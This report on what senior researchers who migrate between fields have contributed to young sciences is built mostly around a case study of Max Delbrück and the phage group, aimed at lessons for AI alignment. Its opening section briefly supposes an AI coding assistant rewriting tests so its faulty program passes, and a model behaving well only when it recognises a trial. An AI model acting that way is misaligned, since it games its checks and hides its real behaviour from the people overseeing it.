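# What senior researchers from other fields have done for young sciences, and what it suggests for AI alignment

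## What counts as a migration between sciences, and how its effect can be judged

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people checking them. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so during training they reward a system for something they can measure, such as approval from human raters or a program that passes its tests. The system may then learn to produce the measured result in a way nobody wanted. For example, a coding assistant might rewrite the tests so that its faulty program passes. People can catch this by reading the code, but checking is much harder when the system's work is more than they can read or beyond what they understand.

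Alignment is a young science, meaning a field without agreed problems, methods or standards for what counts as a result. Some of its researchers examine the internal workings of trained models, some design ways for people to supervise systems stronger than themselves, and some try to prove theorems about idealised agents. Each group has members who doubt that the others are working on the part that matters. The field also has no agreed test of success. A model that behaves well in every trial may have the intended goals, or it may recognise trials and behave differently elsewhere.

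Researchers established in one science have often moved into another while it was young. Physicists went into biology and ecology, and complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, went into cryptography. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists are now moving into alignment. The record of the earlier moves is some of the best evidence of what these newcomers might do, but it is awkward to use and requires some definitions.

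### Migrants, collaborators and borrowers

*Field migration* is a lasting move of a researcher's main work from one discipline (the home field) to another (the receiving field). One example is Wilhelm Wundt, whom textbooks usually credit with founding experimental psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*, Wundt took a doctorate in medicine at Heidelberg in 1856, qualified to teach physiology, and assisted the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz from 1858 until 1865. When Helmholtz left for Berlin in 1871, Heidelberg did not choose Wundt to replace him. Wundt took a chair of "inductive philosophy" at Zürich in 1874 and a chair of philosophy at Leipzig in 1875. He also moved between countries, which is what "migration" means in much writing about scientists' careers, but only his move from physiology to philosophy matters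 here.

A physicist who analyses data for a biologist and then goes back to physics has collaborated but has not migrated. Biologists who learn statistics from a textbook have borrowed a method without anyone changing fields. There is some evidence that the difference matters. Studies of publications call work *disruptive*, roughly, when later papers cite it instead of the work that came before it. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that highly disruptive work becomes less likely as the number of fields in the references rises, while teams with more generalists stay more innovative even after allowing for the number of fields cited. So citing many fields is a poor substitute for a person who has worked in more than one.

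In this report, a *senior researcher* is someone who had independent standing in their home field before moving, whatever their age. A thirty-year-old mathematician with a well-known theorem qualifies, but a sixty-year-old taking up science for the first time does not. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) puts the distinction more harshly, calling anyone who looks like an outsider to a field "either a baby or a barbarian", that is, new to science altogether or an insider of some distant field. Senior migrants are barbarians in this sense, and those of most interest for alignment are also *theorists*, who mainly produce definitions, models and proofs. A theorist might prove that no program can do a certain task quickly, while an experimentalist would write programs and time them.

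Such a person could change a receiving field's *problem choice*, meaning the questions it decides to work on. The field might study why chatbots flatter their users, for example, or instead whether they could hide a plan from them. The person could also change its *rigor*, meaning how exactly it defines claims and how strong the evidence or proof for them must be. "This model contradicted itself in fewer than 1% of these 5,000 conversations" is a tighter claim than "This model is honest", though it may no longer be about honesty. The third thing they could change, *research taste*, is the hardest to pin down. It is the judgement, made before results are in, of which problems, methods and simplifications will prove fruitful. The geneticists who settled on the fruit fly around 1910 showed taste. The fly bred fast and cheaply, and much of what they learned from it about heredity turned out to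 hold for other animals.

### Why a newcomer might matter

Sociologists have offered several reasons to expect migrants to contribute to a new science, and the first is about jobs. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) studied the case of Wundt's psychology. They argued that ideas for an experimental psychology had long existed in several countries without producing a discipline, and that the German universities supplied a motive to change roles. A physiologist had poor prospects of a chair and a philosopher had better ones, but philosophy had less scientific prestige, so a physiologist who crossed over stood to lose status. Wundt resolved this by applying the methods of physiology to the subject matter of philosophy. Ben-David and Collins called this role hybridization and dated psychology's sustained growth from it.

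Historians have disputed their version of events, but the mechanism is still useful because it explains why a migrant might do more than a borrowed technique would. The migrant brings a whole way of working, including standards for good work, and has a personal stake in making it fit. That stake is also a reason for caution, because someone who needs the old methods to work in the new field is not the best judge of whether they do.

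Mulkay (1974), in *Conceptual Displacement and Migration in Science*, gave ideas a more central role, arguing that scientists who change research area innovate by extending concepts they formed in their old area to the new one. The philosopher Donald Schon had also written about the displacement of concepts, but was more critical of it. He observed that a displaced theory brings along assumptions from the older one, "often covertly and uncritically", and took this as a sign of how much of their old thinking people try to keep. The two accounts are compatible, because a physicist who treats a cell as a physical system may see something biologists missed and also leave out something they had good reason to include.

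A third, bolder claim is that scientists at the margin of a field innovate more than those at its centre. Joseph Ben-David wrote in 1960, about the history of medicine, that "inventions are usually made by outsiders", and studies of molecular biology and protein crystallography in the 1970s reached similar conclusions. Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh, who tested the claim in *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983), named the supposed advantage "focused naïveté", meaning a useful ignorance of what everyone in the field assumes.

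Gieryn and Hirsh tested whether marginal scientists had contributed more than their share of innovations in X-ray astronomy, a field that had barely existed before a rocket flight in 1962 detected the first X-ray source beyond the solar system. They came away sceptical. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton objected in a two-page note, *Is the marginality effect all that marginal?* Handberg also criticised the study, and Gieryn and Hirsh replied to both. Much of the disagreement was over how to measure marginality, a basic problem in a field so new. Nearly everyone in early X-ray astronomy had come from another field. Without an established core, it is unclear what a newcomer is marginal to, and the same problem arises in alignment.

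Better data came from InnoCentive, a company that posted research problems on behalf of firms and paid for solutions, which Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the problems. Firms and solvers stayed anonymous to each other, so a solver's reputation could not affect who won. The study covered 166 problems from 26 firms, open to as many as 80,000 registered scientists. More than 14,000 people opened at least one problem statement, 993 sent in a solution, and 59 of those won a prize. Because people chose whether to enter, Jeppesen and Lakhani modelled the decision to submit before modelling the chance of winning. Solvers were more likely to win the further they rated the problem's field from their own expertise. In one anecdote that Jeppesen and Lakhani retell,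 a physicist used the principles of electromagnetism to solve what a firm had thought was a chemistry problem.

This is decent evidence that distance can help under favourable conditions. Specialists had mostly tried the problems and failed, so the ones that specialist knowledge solves easily were already gone. Each problem also came with written criteria for success, which Jeppesen and Lakhani treat as a precondition for opening a problem to outsiders. Alignment lacks such criteria for its central questions. Nobody at InnoCentive migrated, either, and the physicist presumably went back to physics after solving one problem and collecting the money.

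The people whom alignment might recruit also differ in social standing from the outsiders these theories describe. Jeppesen and Lakhani distinguish technical marginality, which is distance in expertise, from social marginality, which is distance from the establishment of one's own profession. They used gender as a proxy for social marginality, because science had long kept women out of its inner circles, and found that women did significantly better than men. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory, as *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) summarises it, likewise expects challenges to authority to come from people with little capital in a field, including standing and connections as well as money. An eminent mathematician entering alignment is technically marginal but belongs to the establishment of mathematics, and so may lack whatever advantage outsiders gain from having no position to protect.

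### Two traps in arguing from famous cases

People remember Max Delbrück, a physicist who helped to found molecular biology, but few could name the physicists who tried biology in the same decades and contributed nothing lasting. Arguing from the famous names alone is survivorship bias, and it will make almost any risky move look wise.

*The genius of the amateur*, an essay in the magazine Works in Progress that praises outsiders, defines them so broadly that it would be hard to find a breakthrough without one. Its opening examples are a draper who first saw bacteria, a clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, and a musician who discovered Uranus. Its definition covers people from other disciplines, people outside established institutions, and people too young to belong to the senior establishment. It counts Werner Heisenberg, a trained physicist who worked in physics,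 because he was 25. The essay also finds that, among about 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, 18 had citations that connect AI with brain science, and 14 of those 18 were at least partly interdisciplinary by training. But we would expect people who win prizes for connecting two fields to be trained in both, and the count doesn't show how many people with the same training tried to connect them and failed.

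The histories don't show how many outsiders and insiders attempted great discoveries, so they can't show whether being an outsider helped. Suppose outsiders made eight of a field's ten great discoveries. If they were also 80% of the people attempting such discoveries, being an outsider gave them no advantage, and if they were 95%, it was a disadvantage. The InnoCentive study is stronger evidence than the histories because it also counts the people who failed. Of the 993 people who submitted a solution, 934 won nothing. Large studies of publications, which count forgotten papers as well as celebrated ones, find that work far from a researcher's earlier subject does worse on average, an effect known as the pivot penalty.

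Selection can also bias a sample against migrants. *The Longevity of Innovation* reports that scientists who repeatedly enter unfamiliar domains are the best able to keep innovating through a career, but publish fewer papers than others. A sample of researchers chosen by their output will miss some of them.

The other trap is the counterfactual. A migrant may have made a discovery that someone else would have made the following year. Historians have long known of "multiples", discoveries that two or more people made independently, and some took them as proof that scientific progress is inevitable and individuals hardly matter. Simonton tested that reading in the late 1970s with a model that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had suggested. Treat each possible discovery as a target that researchers hit at random and independently of one another. If the average number of hits per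 target is *m*, the chance that exactly *k* people make a given discovery is

*P*(*k*) = *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> *m*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

which is the Poisson distribution. Set *m* at 1 for illustration. Then about 37% of possible discoveries go unmade, 37% have exactly one discoverer and 26% have two or more. Of the discoveries that somebody did make, then, about 42% had a second discoverer. Take away the one person who made any of the other 58%, and nobody makes it in that period.

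Simonton found that a distribution of this kind predicted almost all the variation in the historical lists of multiples. In a later analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the pattern best, the ripeness of the times came second, and individual genius came last. As Simonton noted, the lists probably undercount multiples. Researchers usually drop a problem once somebody else has published the answer, so the real share of replaceable discoverers is higher than the lists suggest, by an unknown amount. These findings give little support to a general rule that discoverers are replaceable or that they are not, so judging a particular migrant's effect requires looking for rivals. Ben-David and Collins's account of Wundt gives some reason to think he was replaceable, since any able physiologist with the same poor prospects had the same motive.

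### Four questions for each case

The histories are still useful despite the traps, but the traps change what we should ask about them. Four questions apply to every migrant, successful or not.

1. *Which problem did the newcomer choose?* The comparison is with what the receiving field was working on at the time. A migrant who solves a problem the field already had on its list has done something different from one who persuades it to work on a new problem, and the second is harder to credit to anyone else.

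2. *What standard of evidence did they bring?* It might be proof, quantitative prediction, a controlled experiment or an exact definition. It matters whether people in the field took the standard up, and whether it suited the subject, because a proof about a badly chosen model can be flawless and still tell nobody anything about the world.

3. *What did they wrongly dismiss?* This is where Schon's covert assumptions do their damage, and eminence makes it worse because others defer to it. Isaac Newton, advising on the prize that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, insisted that only astronomical methods could work. Jeppesen and Lakhani tell the story for the sake of the winner, the carpenter and clockmaker John Harrison, whose answer was a better clock. It is just as instructive about Newton.

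4. *Who would otherwise have done the work?* A good answer has names and dates in it: who else was close, what they lacked, and how many years the migrant saved. A few years' gain can be worth a great deal to a field in a hurry. The answer should also count what the home field lost, since a theorist who leaves number theory stops proving theorems there.

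## Max Delbrück and the phage group

Max Delbrück (1906–1981) trained as a theoretical physicist in Germany and spent the middle of his career on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In 1969 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Salvador Luria, an Italian physician, and Alfred Hershey, an American microbiologist. The three formed the core of the phage group, a loose circle of researchers who used phages to find out what genes are and how they multiply. Their work became one of the foundations of molecular biology, which explains heredity and other life processes by the structure and behaviour of large molecules.

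### From quantum mechanics to the gene

Delbrück earned his doctorate at Göttingen in 1930 with a calculation of the chemical bond between two lithium atoms. The next year he went to Copenhagen on a Rockefeller fellowship to work with the physicist Niels Bohr, who was developing an idea he called complementarity. Light behaves as a wave in some experiments and as a stream of particles in others, and no single experiment shows both. Bohr argued that the two descriptions exclude each other and that physics needs them both. He suspected that something similar was true in biology. An observer could watch an animal live and behave, or find out where all its molecules were, but perhaps not both, because locating every molecule would kill the animal.

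Bohr set this out in August 1932 in a lecture called "Light and Life", to a congress of physicians who treated patients with light. Delbrück, then 25, took the night train from Berlin to hear it. *Max Delbrück* (Harding, 1979) records his memories of the event. An analogy with the hydrogen atom won him over. A hydrogen atom is only a proton and an electron, but classical physics cannot account for it, however long anybody calculates. Perhaps biochemists could likewise go on analysing the compounds in a cell and never explain what makes it alive. Most physicists knew too little biology to care about this idea, and the biochemists who noticed it dismissed it.

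Delbrück had already taken a step towards biology before the lecture that is usually credited for his move. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, describes the lecture as confirming a decision. Delbrück could have become Wolfgang Pauli's assistant in Zürich but chose a job with the physicist Lise Meitner in Berlin, later saying he had wanted to be near the biology institutes there. By 1978 he was less sure of his reason. "I don't remember what the actual motivation was," he told Harding, adding that he may have feared he was not good enough for Pauli.

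In Berlin he was supposed to advise Meitner on theory. He also belonged to a group of five or six theoretical physicists who held private seminars, mostly at his mother's house, while the Nazis were driving Jewish colleagues out of their jobs. At his suggestion they brought in biologists and biochemists. These included the Russian geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, who irradiated fruit flies and counted the resulting mutations, and K. G. Zimmer, who measured the doses. In 1935 Delbrück, Timoféeff-Ressovsky and Zimmer published a long paper on the nature of mutations and genes.

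The experiments showed that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the radiation dose, measured by the ionisations it caused. It made no difference whether the rays were hard or soft, or whether the flies received the dose all at once or in portions. Delbrück supplied most of the interpretation. He pictured the gene as a molecule whose atoms sit in deep energy wells. Ordinary heat almost never shifts them, which would explain why genes stay the same for generations. In this picture, a mutation is a change of the molecule into a different stable state, and an ionisation delivers enough energy to cause it.

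The paper appeared in a Göttingen academy's proceedings, which Delbrück said nobody read, and it became famous only ten years later, when Erwin Schrödinger based a chapter of *What Is Life?* on it. Delbrück came to think the argument was rather weak. In 1935 nobody could tell a change at one point of a gene from the loss of a stretch of chromosome, or show that radiation caused the same kind of mutation as arises naturally. By 1978 he believed that radiation caused a different kind. He had also quickly concluded that irradiating flies was a poor way to learn more about the gene.

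Delbrück's chance to leave came by accident, when an official from the Rockefeller Foundation's Paris office who was checking on former fellows found him reading a book by the geneticist R. A. Fisher and suggested a fellowship in London. Delbrück said he would rather go to Pasadena, where Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) led the world in fruit-fly genetics. He also had a reason to leave Germany. Anyone who wanted to lecture at a university there had to attend a Nazi indoctrination camp, and after he had attended two, the organisers still did not consider him politically mature. Ben-David and Collins explained Wundt's change of field by a blocked career, and Delbrück's career was also blocked, though by the regime. He could still return to his old job, because Meitner and her colleague Otto Hahn had guaranteed it.

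Delbrück was 31 when he reached California in 1937. He had a doctorate, a few papers and the good opinion of several of the best physicists alive, but he had never held a university post in Germany or led a group. His best-known result in physics, a prediction about how gamma rays scatter near an atomic nucleus, appeared in a short appendix to another paper and was named after him only when Hans Bethe took up the problem some twenty years later. He was hardly senior, if that means having independent standing in physics before he left it. He was a promising junior physicist who became eminent in biology, so his case is poor evidence about what difference eminence makes to a researcher who changes fields.

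### Counting viruses by eye

At Caltech, Delbrück tried to learn fly genetics from the literature and failed. The notation had become so dense that "every genotype was about a mile long", as he put it to Harding. Then he missed a seminar on phages because he was camping, so he went to ask the speaker, Emory Ellis, what it had been about.

Ellis was a physical chemist on a cancer fellowship. He thought that viruses might play a part in cancer and that the viruses of bacteria might be the best ones to study. He had taught himself bacteriology, got a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a friend, and used a litre of Los Angeles sewage to isolate a phage that attacked it. When he spread bacteria and a few phages on a plate of nutrient jelly, the bacteria grew overnight into a cloudy layer. Wherever a phage had landed, it and its descendants killed the bacteria around them and left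 a clear hole, or plaque, about a millimetre wide. By counting the holes, Ellis could count individual virus particles without a microscope. Delbrück remembered being overwhelmed at the prospect of "simple experiments on something like atoms in biology", and asked to join in.

In 1939 the two published the one-step growth experiment, which makes a population of phages multiply at the same time. The experimenter mixes phages and bacteria for a few minutes, so that many bacteria are infected at nearly the same time, then dilutes the mixture heavily, so that newly released phages rarely find another host. The experimenter then spreads samples on plates at intervals. An infected bacterium makes only one plaque, however many phages are inside it, because it bursts in one place. The plaque count therefore stays level for a latent period of about 20 minutes, climbs steeply as the cells burst, and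 levels off again about a hundred times higher. The height of the step gives the average number of phages that one infected bacterium releases. Another method, the single-burst experiment, gave the number for individual cells.

Delbrück deserves only part of the credit for this. The geneticist Hermann Muller had suggested in 1922 that phages were the simplest model for studying genes, Macfarlane Burnet had anticipated the single-burst experiment, and Ellis already had something like a growth curve when Delbrück arrived. Delbrück added mathematics, including formulas for how fast phages attach to bacteria and a way to estimate what share of phages produce plaques. Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who later worked with the group, thought the resulting papers formed "a little green island of logic" in the confused literature on phages.

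Delbrück also kept working on phages, which may have mattered more. Ellis returned to mouse tumours after a year because his funder wanted work closer to cancer. Burnet had changed field, and Martin Schlesinger, another pioneer, had died in 1936. Neither left pupils who continued the work. Delbrück wanted to understand heredity in general, and in phages he had found a *model system*, a simple object that researchers agree to study in place of the complicated one they want to understand. Almost no other researchers had yet agreed to use phages this way.

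### The fluctuation test

When his fellowship ran out, Delbrück became a physics instructor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, earning $2,500 a year. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on the understanding that he could spend half his time on biology. At the end of 1940 he met Luria, a refugee from Italy who was working on phages in New York. *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies*, published by Genes to Genomes, says that Luria had been bored with medicine and had read the 1935 paper in Rome while dabbling in physics.

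Their best-known work began with a familiar observation. When phages attack a cloudy culture of bacteria, the bacteria burst and the liquid clears within hours. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria have survived and their descendants resist that virus. Bacteriologists had disagreed since the 1920s about where the survivors came from, and the dispute touched on whether bacteria had genes at all. In his introduction to a 2001 reissue of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins quotes the biologist Julian Huxley's view that bacteria "have no genes in the sense of accurately quantized portions of hereditary substance".

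Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, compared two hypotheses. The acquired immunity hypothesis was that every bacterium has a small chance of surviving an attack, and that survivors become immune and pass immunity on. The mutation hypothesis was that bacteria occasionally become resistant by chance while the culture is growing, before any virus is present, and that the virus then kills the others. They could not test the hypotheses directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus, and after exposure both hypotheses predict resistant offspring.

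Luria first tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as the mutation hypothesis implies, but the numbers varied wildly from day to day. In February 1943, at a faculty dance at Indiana University, he watched a colleague lose dimes in a slot machine and then hit the jackpot, and he realised that mutations would produce similarly uneven results. A bacterium that mutates just before the virus arrives leaves one resistant cell, but one that mutates ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Under the mutation hypothesis, most cultures should therefore contain few resistant bacteria or none, and a few should contain a great many.

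In an example from Robbins, 12 of 64 bacteria are resistant. Dividing the 64 at random into eight groups of eight gives a mean of 1.5 resistant bacteria per group. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is between about 1.25 and 1.75 in four typical random divisions. If the bacteria are instead grouped by descent, so that the resistant ones fall into two families, with eight in one group and four in another, the mean is still 1.5 but the variance is 7.75.

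Acquired immunity corresponds to the random deal. Each of the very many bacteria has the same tiny chance of survival, so the number of survivors per culture follows the Poisson distribution, which Simonton also applied to multiple discoveries. The variance of this distribution equals its mean.

For mutation, the variance has to be calculated. Call the final number of bacteria in a culture *N*, and let *a* be the chance that a bacterium mutates in one unit of time. Luria and Delbrück chose the unit so that a population grows by a factor of *e*<sup>*t*</sup> in time *t*, which makes the unit equal to the division time divided by ln 2. At a time *τ* before the test, the culture held *Ne*<sup>−*τ*</sup> bacteria, so a short interval d*τ* produced on average *aNe*<sup>−*τ*</sup> d*τ* mutations. By the time of the test, each of those mutants had grown into a family of *e*<sup>*τ*</sup>, so the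 interval contributes *aN* d*τ* to the mean number of mutants. Early and late mutations therefore contribute equally to the mean, because the early ones are rarer by the same factor that their families are larger.

The variance behaves differently. The number of mutations in the interval is a Poisson number, so its variance equals its mean, but multiplying a random number by *e*<sup>*τ*</sup> multiplies its variance by *e*<sup>2*τ*</sup>. The contribution is therefore *aNe*<sup>*τ*</sup> d*τ*, and early mutations dominate. Adding up over the whole time *t* for which the culture grew gives

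mean = *aNt*, variance = *aN*(*e*<sup>*t*</sup> − 1).

For cultures that grow from 100 bacteria to 240 million, this formula gives a variance more than 100,000 times the mean. Nobody would observe that in a few dozen cultures, because it depends on very early mutations, which hardly ever happen. Luria and Delbrück therefore left out of the calculation any mutations before the time when the first was likely to have occurred in any of the cultures. The corrected variance was smaller but still far above the mean.

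Luria started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria, so that it was unlikely to contain a resistant cell at first. After the cultures had grown, he spread them on plates covered with virus. As a control, he plated several samples from the same culture. Their counts could differ only by chance in sampling.

| What Luria plated | Plates counted | Mean resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
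| Samples from one culture | 10 | 16.7 | 15 |
| Samples from one culture | 10 | 51.4 | 27 |
| Samples from one culture | 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Separate cultures, experiment 10 | 8 | 23.8 | 84 |
| Separate cultures, experiment 16 | 20 | 11.35 | 694 |
| Separate cultures, experiment 17 | 12 | 30 | 6,620 |
| Separate cultures, experiment 23 | 87 | 28.6 | 6,431 |

In experiment 16, eleven of the twenty plates had no resistant colonies, and three had 107, 64 and 35. Acquired immunity cannot easily account for such variation. But the results fit the mutation theory less closely than the story usually suggests. In experiment 23, the standard deviation was 2.8 times the mean, while the theory predicted 1.5 times and a Poisson distribution would have given about 0.2. Luria and Delbrück acknowledged that in nearly every experiment the counts varied more than they had predicted, and suggested reasons,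 such as a higher mutation rate in fast-growing bacteria.

The same data yield a mutation rate, and here the method is simple enough to follow with a pocket calculator. Mutations (as opposed to resistant bacteria) should follow a Poisson distribution, so if cultures have *m* mutations on average, the fraction with none is

*p*<sub>0</sub> = *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>.

In experiment 23 Luria plated the whole of every culture, so he could tell which had no resistant bacteria. Of the 87 cultures, 29 had none, so *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.33 and *m*, the average number of mutations per culture, is −ln 0.33, or 1.10. *m* also equals *a* times the number of bacteria added during growth, which is practically *N*, or 2.4 × 10<sup>8</sup>. Dividing gives *a* ≈ 0.46 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per bacterium per time unit (the paper has 0.47, presumably from less rounded figures). Multiplying by ln 2 converts this to 0.32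 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per division, or about one mutation in 300 million divisions. A second method, which used the average number of resistant bacteria, gave 2.45 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per time unit across ten experiments, about five times as much. Mutations early in a culture's growth produce large families of resistant bacteria, which raise that average but don't affect *p*<sub>0</sub>.

Luria had the idea and Delbrück did the mathematics. A footnote in the paper reads "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L." Accounts differ on the order of events. In Hayes's version, Luria wrote to Delbrück about the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück sent back a complete theory on which to base the experiments. In Robbins's, Luria had results within 48 hours and then wrote to Delbrück, who answered on a postcard that he was working out the theory. In both versions the statistical insight came from Luria,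 a physician who had studied some physics, though people like to credit it to a physicist's training. Delbrück turned it into exact predictions and a measured rate. *Mutations of Bacteria* set a new standard of rigor for bacterial genetics, and *Nearly a century of discoveries in bacterial genetics and their continuing impact* still credits the experiments with establishing that mutation could be studied quantitatively.

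The result does not show that mutation never responds to circumstances, though later biologists sometimes read it that way. *What is mutation?* points out that the experiment showed mutations occurring before exposure to a phage, and that bacteria raise their mutation rate under stress such as starvation. Luck may also have helped the experiment. Bacteria have several defences against phages, and *Historical Highlight* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) notes that a different strain of *E. coli* might have given results that were harder to interpret.

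### Seven phages and a summer course

Until 1944 most phage researchers worked on viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. A researcher in St. Louis could not tell whether a result from New York was wrong or merely true of a different virus. Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, in which members agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infected *E. coli* strain B. The agreement took little effort and required no discovery, but it let researchers compare and combine results from different laboratories.

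The following summer Delbrück organised a course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. It ran for 26 years in a row, and he was the main instructor for the first three. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers, because he had tried to teach the subject to Vanderbilt undergraduates and found they could not divide 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> by 3 × 10<sup>4</sup>. He credited Luria with seeing that phage research needed more people, and Hayes credits the laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, with making the course possible. Demerec was a classical geneticist who had given up fruit flies for bacteria and phages without waiting for a physicist to show him the way.

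Well over 400 people took the course. Of the roughly 130 who attended in its first decade, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high rate for a summer course, though some of them were presumably already planning to enter the field. Delbrück thought one of the course's main effects was to create readers from other fields who could follow a phage paper.

He returned to Caltech as a professor of biology in 1947, and his laboratory there became the centre of the group. He told Harding that his classroom teaching had been poor because he usually picked a subject he wanted to learn himself and never had a firm grasp of it. He was known for responding to new results with "I don't believe a word of it", and for telling seminar speakers that theirs was the worst seminar he had ever heard. He walked out of talks, and thought others should do so more often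 instead of sitting through what they did not understand. When members of the laboratory preferred experiments to writing, he took them to Caltech's marine station for three days. They criticised one another's drafts while his wife Manny typed, and everyone came back with a finished paper.

This harshness came with an unusual openness about unfinished work, which Delbrück said he had copied from Bohr's circle in Copenhagen. People were expected to tell one another what they were doing and not care who had priority. Most of the testimony that this approach worked comes from people who flourished under it. George Streisinger, who received the remark about the worst seminar, wrote of his admiration and love for Delbrück. Students who were driven out of science by such a remark did not contribute to the memorial volumes.

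Gunther Stent, a member of the group, credited it with bringing to microbial genetics "previously unknown standards of experimental design, deductive logic, and data evaluation". But Delbrück thought researchers could be too careful. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco did not always put their plates in the same place, and this led them to discover that daylight can rescue bacteria and phages from ultraviolet damage. More careful workers, including Luria and Delbrück, had kept the lighting constant and missed the effect. Delbrück called this the principle of limited sloppiness, which infuriated Kelner.

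In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the phage group as a test case for how new specialties form. Hayes reports Mullins's finding that, up to 1953, recruits to phage research came in about equal proportions from the physical and the biological sciences, so the familiar picture of physicists invading biology fits about half of them. Hayes also reports that Mullins thought the excitement in a growing cluster of researchers probably has to come from someone with Delbrück's force of personality.

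Mullins later developed a general model, which Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarises. In this model, a coherent group with a research programme grows into a cluster, typically at one institution. If the cluster succeeds, its students establish their own reputations, the new approach outgrows the institution, and the cluster disperses. The phage group followed this course closely. Its first meeting, in 1947, drew eight people. By the early 1950s members had carried the work from Caltech to Paris, Copenhagen and Geneva, and the annual meetings at Cold Spring Harbor later drew hundreds. But Mullins's inquiry began with this group, so its fit is not an independent test of the model. According to the glossary, most groups fail. Some of those must also have had forceful leaders.

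### What genes are made of

The group's central question was how one phage enters a bacterium and a hundred or more come out half an hour later. In 1946 Delbrück admitted in a public lecture that he and his colleagues had found no way to count the phages inside an infected cell. August Doermann, who had trained as a geneticist, found a way between 1949 and 1952 by breaking cells open at intervals. For about the first 12 minutes he found no infective phage, not even the one that had entered, so phages evidently did not multiply by dividing in two, as bacteria do.

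Hershey and Martha Chase explained why in 1952. A phage consists of about equal parts of protein and DNA, and either might have been the genetic material. Hershey and Chase labelled the protein with radioactive sulphur, which DNA lacks, and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, which protein almost entirely lacks. They let the phages infect bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to shear off whatever remained attached to the outside of the cells. Most of the sulphur came off with the empty phage coats, and most of the phosphorus had gone into the cells. The infected cells still produced new phages, so the DNA was evidently carrying the instructions.

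Another laboratory had reached this conclusion eight years earlier. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute in New York reported that a purified substance from one type of pneumococcus (a bacterium that causes pneumonia) could permanently change another type, and that the substance was DNA. The phage group knew of this work. Both Delbrück and Luria had visited Avery, and in 1943 Avery's brother, who worked at Vanderbilt, had shown Delbrück a letter describing the discovery.

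Hayes lists reasons for the group's indifference to Avery's work. The effect seemed peculiar to the sugar coat of one species, chemists thought DNA was too monotonous to carry much information, and a trace of protein in Avery's preparations might have been responsible. These were fair doubts in 1944, but Hershey and Chase did not answer them with stricter evidence. Hayes calls their experiment the less rigorous of the two, and some protein did enter the cells. The group found it easier to accept because one of its members had done it, on a phage they all knew and with a result in familiar terms. Sharing a model system had probably also made Avery's finding easier to ignore. *When does Information become Knowledge?* (Wyatt, 1972) uses this early history to examine how published findings become accepted knowledge.

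James Watson, who had trained as a biologist and earned his doctorate under Luria, found the double-helix structure of DNA with Francis Crick the following year. He described it in a letter to Delbrück before announcing it. Delbrück thought the structure was obviously right and compared its discovery to that of the atomic nucleus.

### What Delbrück dismissed

The double helix also ended the search that had brought Delbrück into biology. As late as 1949 he told an audience in Connecticut that some features of the living cell, "including perhaps even replication", might not be reducible to atomic physics and might need a new conceptual language. But physics was enough to explain replication. Each strand of the double helix serves as a template for the other, and ordinary weak chemical bonds hold the base pairs together. No new law of life has been found since.

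Bohr's idea was still useful to Delbrück, although it was wrong. He told Harding that he was attracted less by the paradox than by the hope of "finding a simplicity behind complexities", as Mendel had found a simple algebra behind heredity. That hope led him to look for the smallest thing that reproduces, which was a good approach whether or not biology had laws of its own. When Harding asked whether his training in physics had influenced his choice of organisms and problems, he said no and credited this philosophical motive. He also thought that physicists had given biology an immense number of techniques, such as X-ray analysis and radioactive tracers, but few concepts.

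Delbrück's distrust of biochemistry did more harm. He never studied chemistry as a student, and was impatient with researchers who traced how cells turn one small molecule into another. He argued that although geneticists had shown that a gene controls the making of an enzyme, studying what enzymes do would never reveal how the gene makes the enzyme, or how it makes another gene. He still defended this in 1978, while conceding that he had been "glib and arrogant" about it. He was right about the biochemistry of the 1930s, but the answer to his question was a chemical structure. Luria said that he and Delbrück had reacted against biochemistry, partly unconsciously, and had not much cared whether genes were protein or nucleic acid. According to *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, two groups behind the revolution in molecular biology, Delbrück's and the biochemist Arthur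 Kornberg's, "hardly exchanged information". Delbrück's attitude to biochemistry is close to what Schon warned of in people who carry their old way of thinking into a new subject.

Delbrück was also wrong about lysogeny. Some phages can lie dormant in a bacterium and its descendants until, many generations later, one of the bacteria bursts and releases new phages. Researchers had reported this since the 1920s, but Delbrück did not believe it. He knew of the claim, since *Mutations of Bacteria* reports tests for hidden virus in the resistant strains, which found none. André Lwoff, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, took up the problem in about 1949 and settled it by following single bacteria and their offspring. The phage treaty had made the mistake easier to maintain, because all seven agreed phages kill their hosts and none can lie dormant. Research on lysogeny later became one of the main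 ways biologists learned how cells switch genes on and off.

### Who else was close

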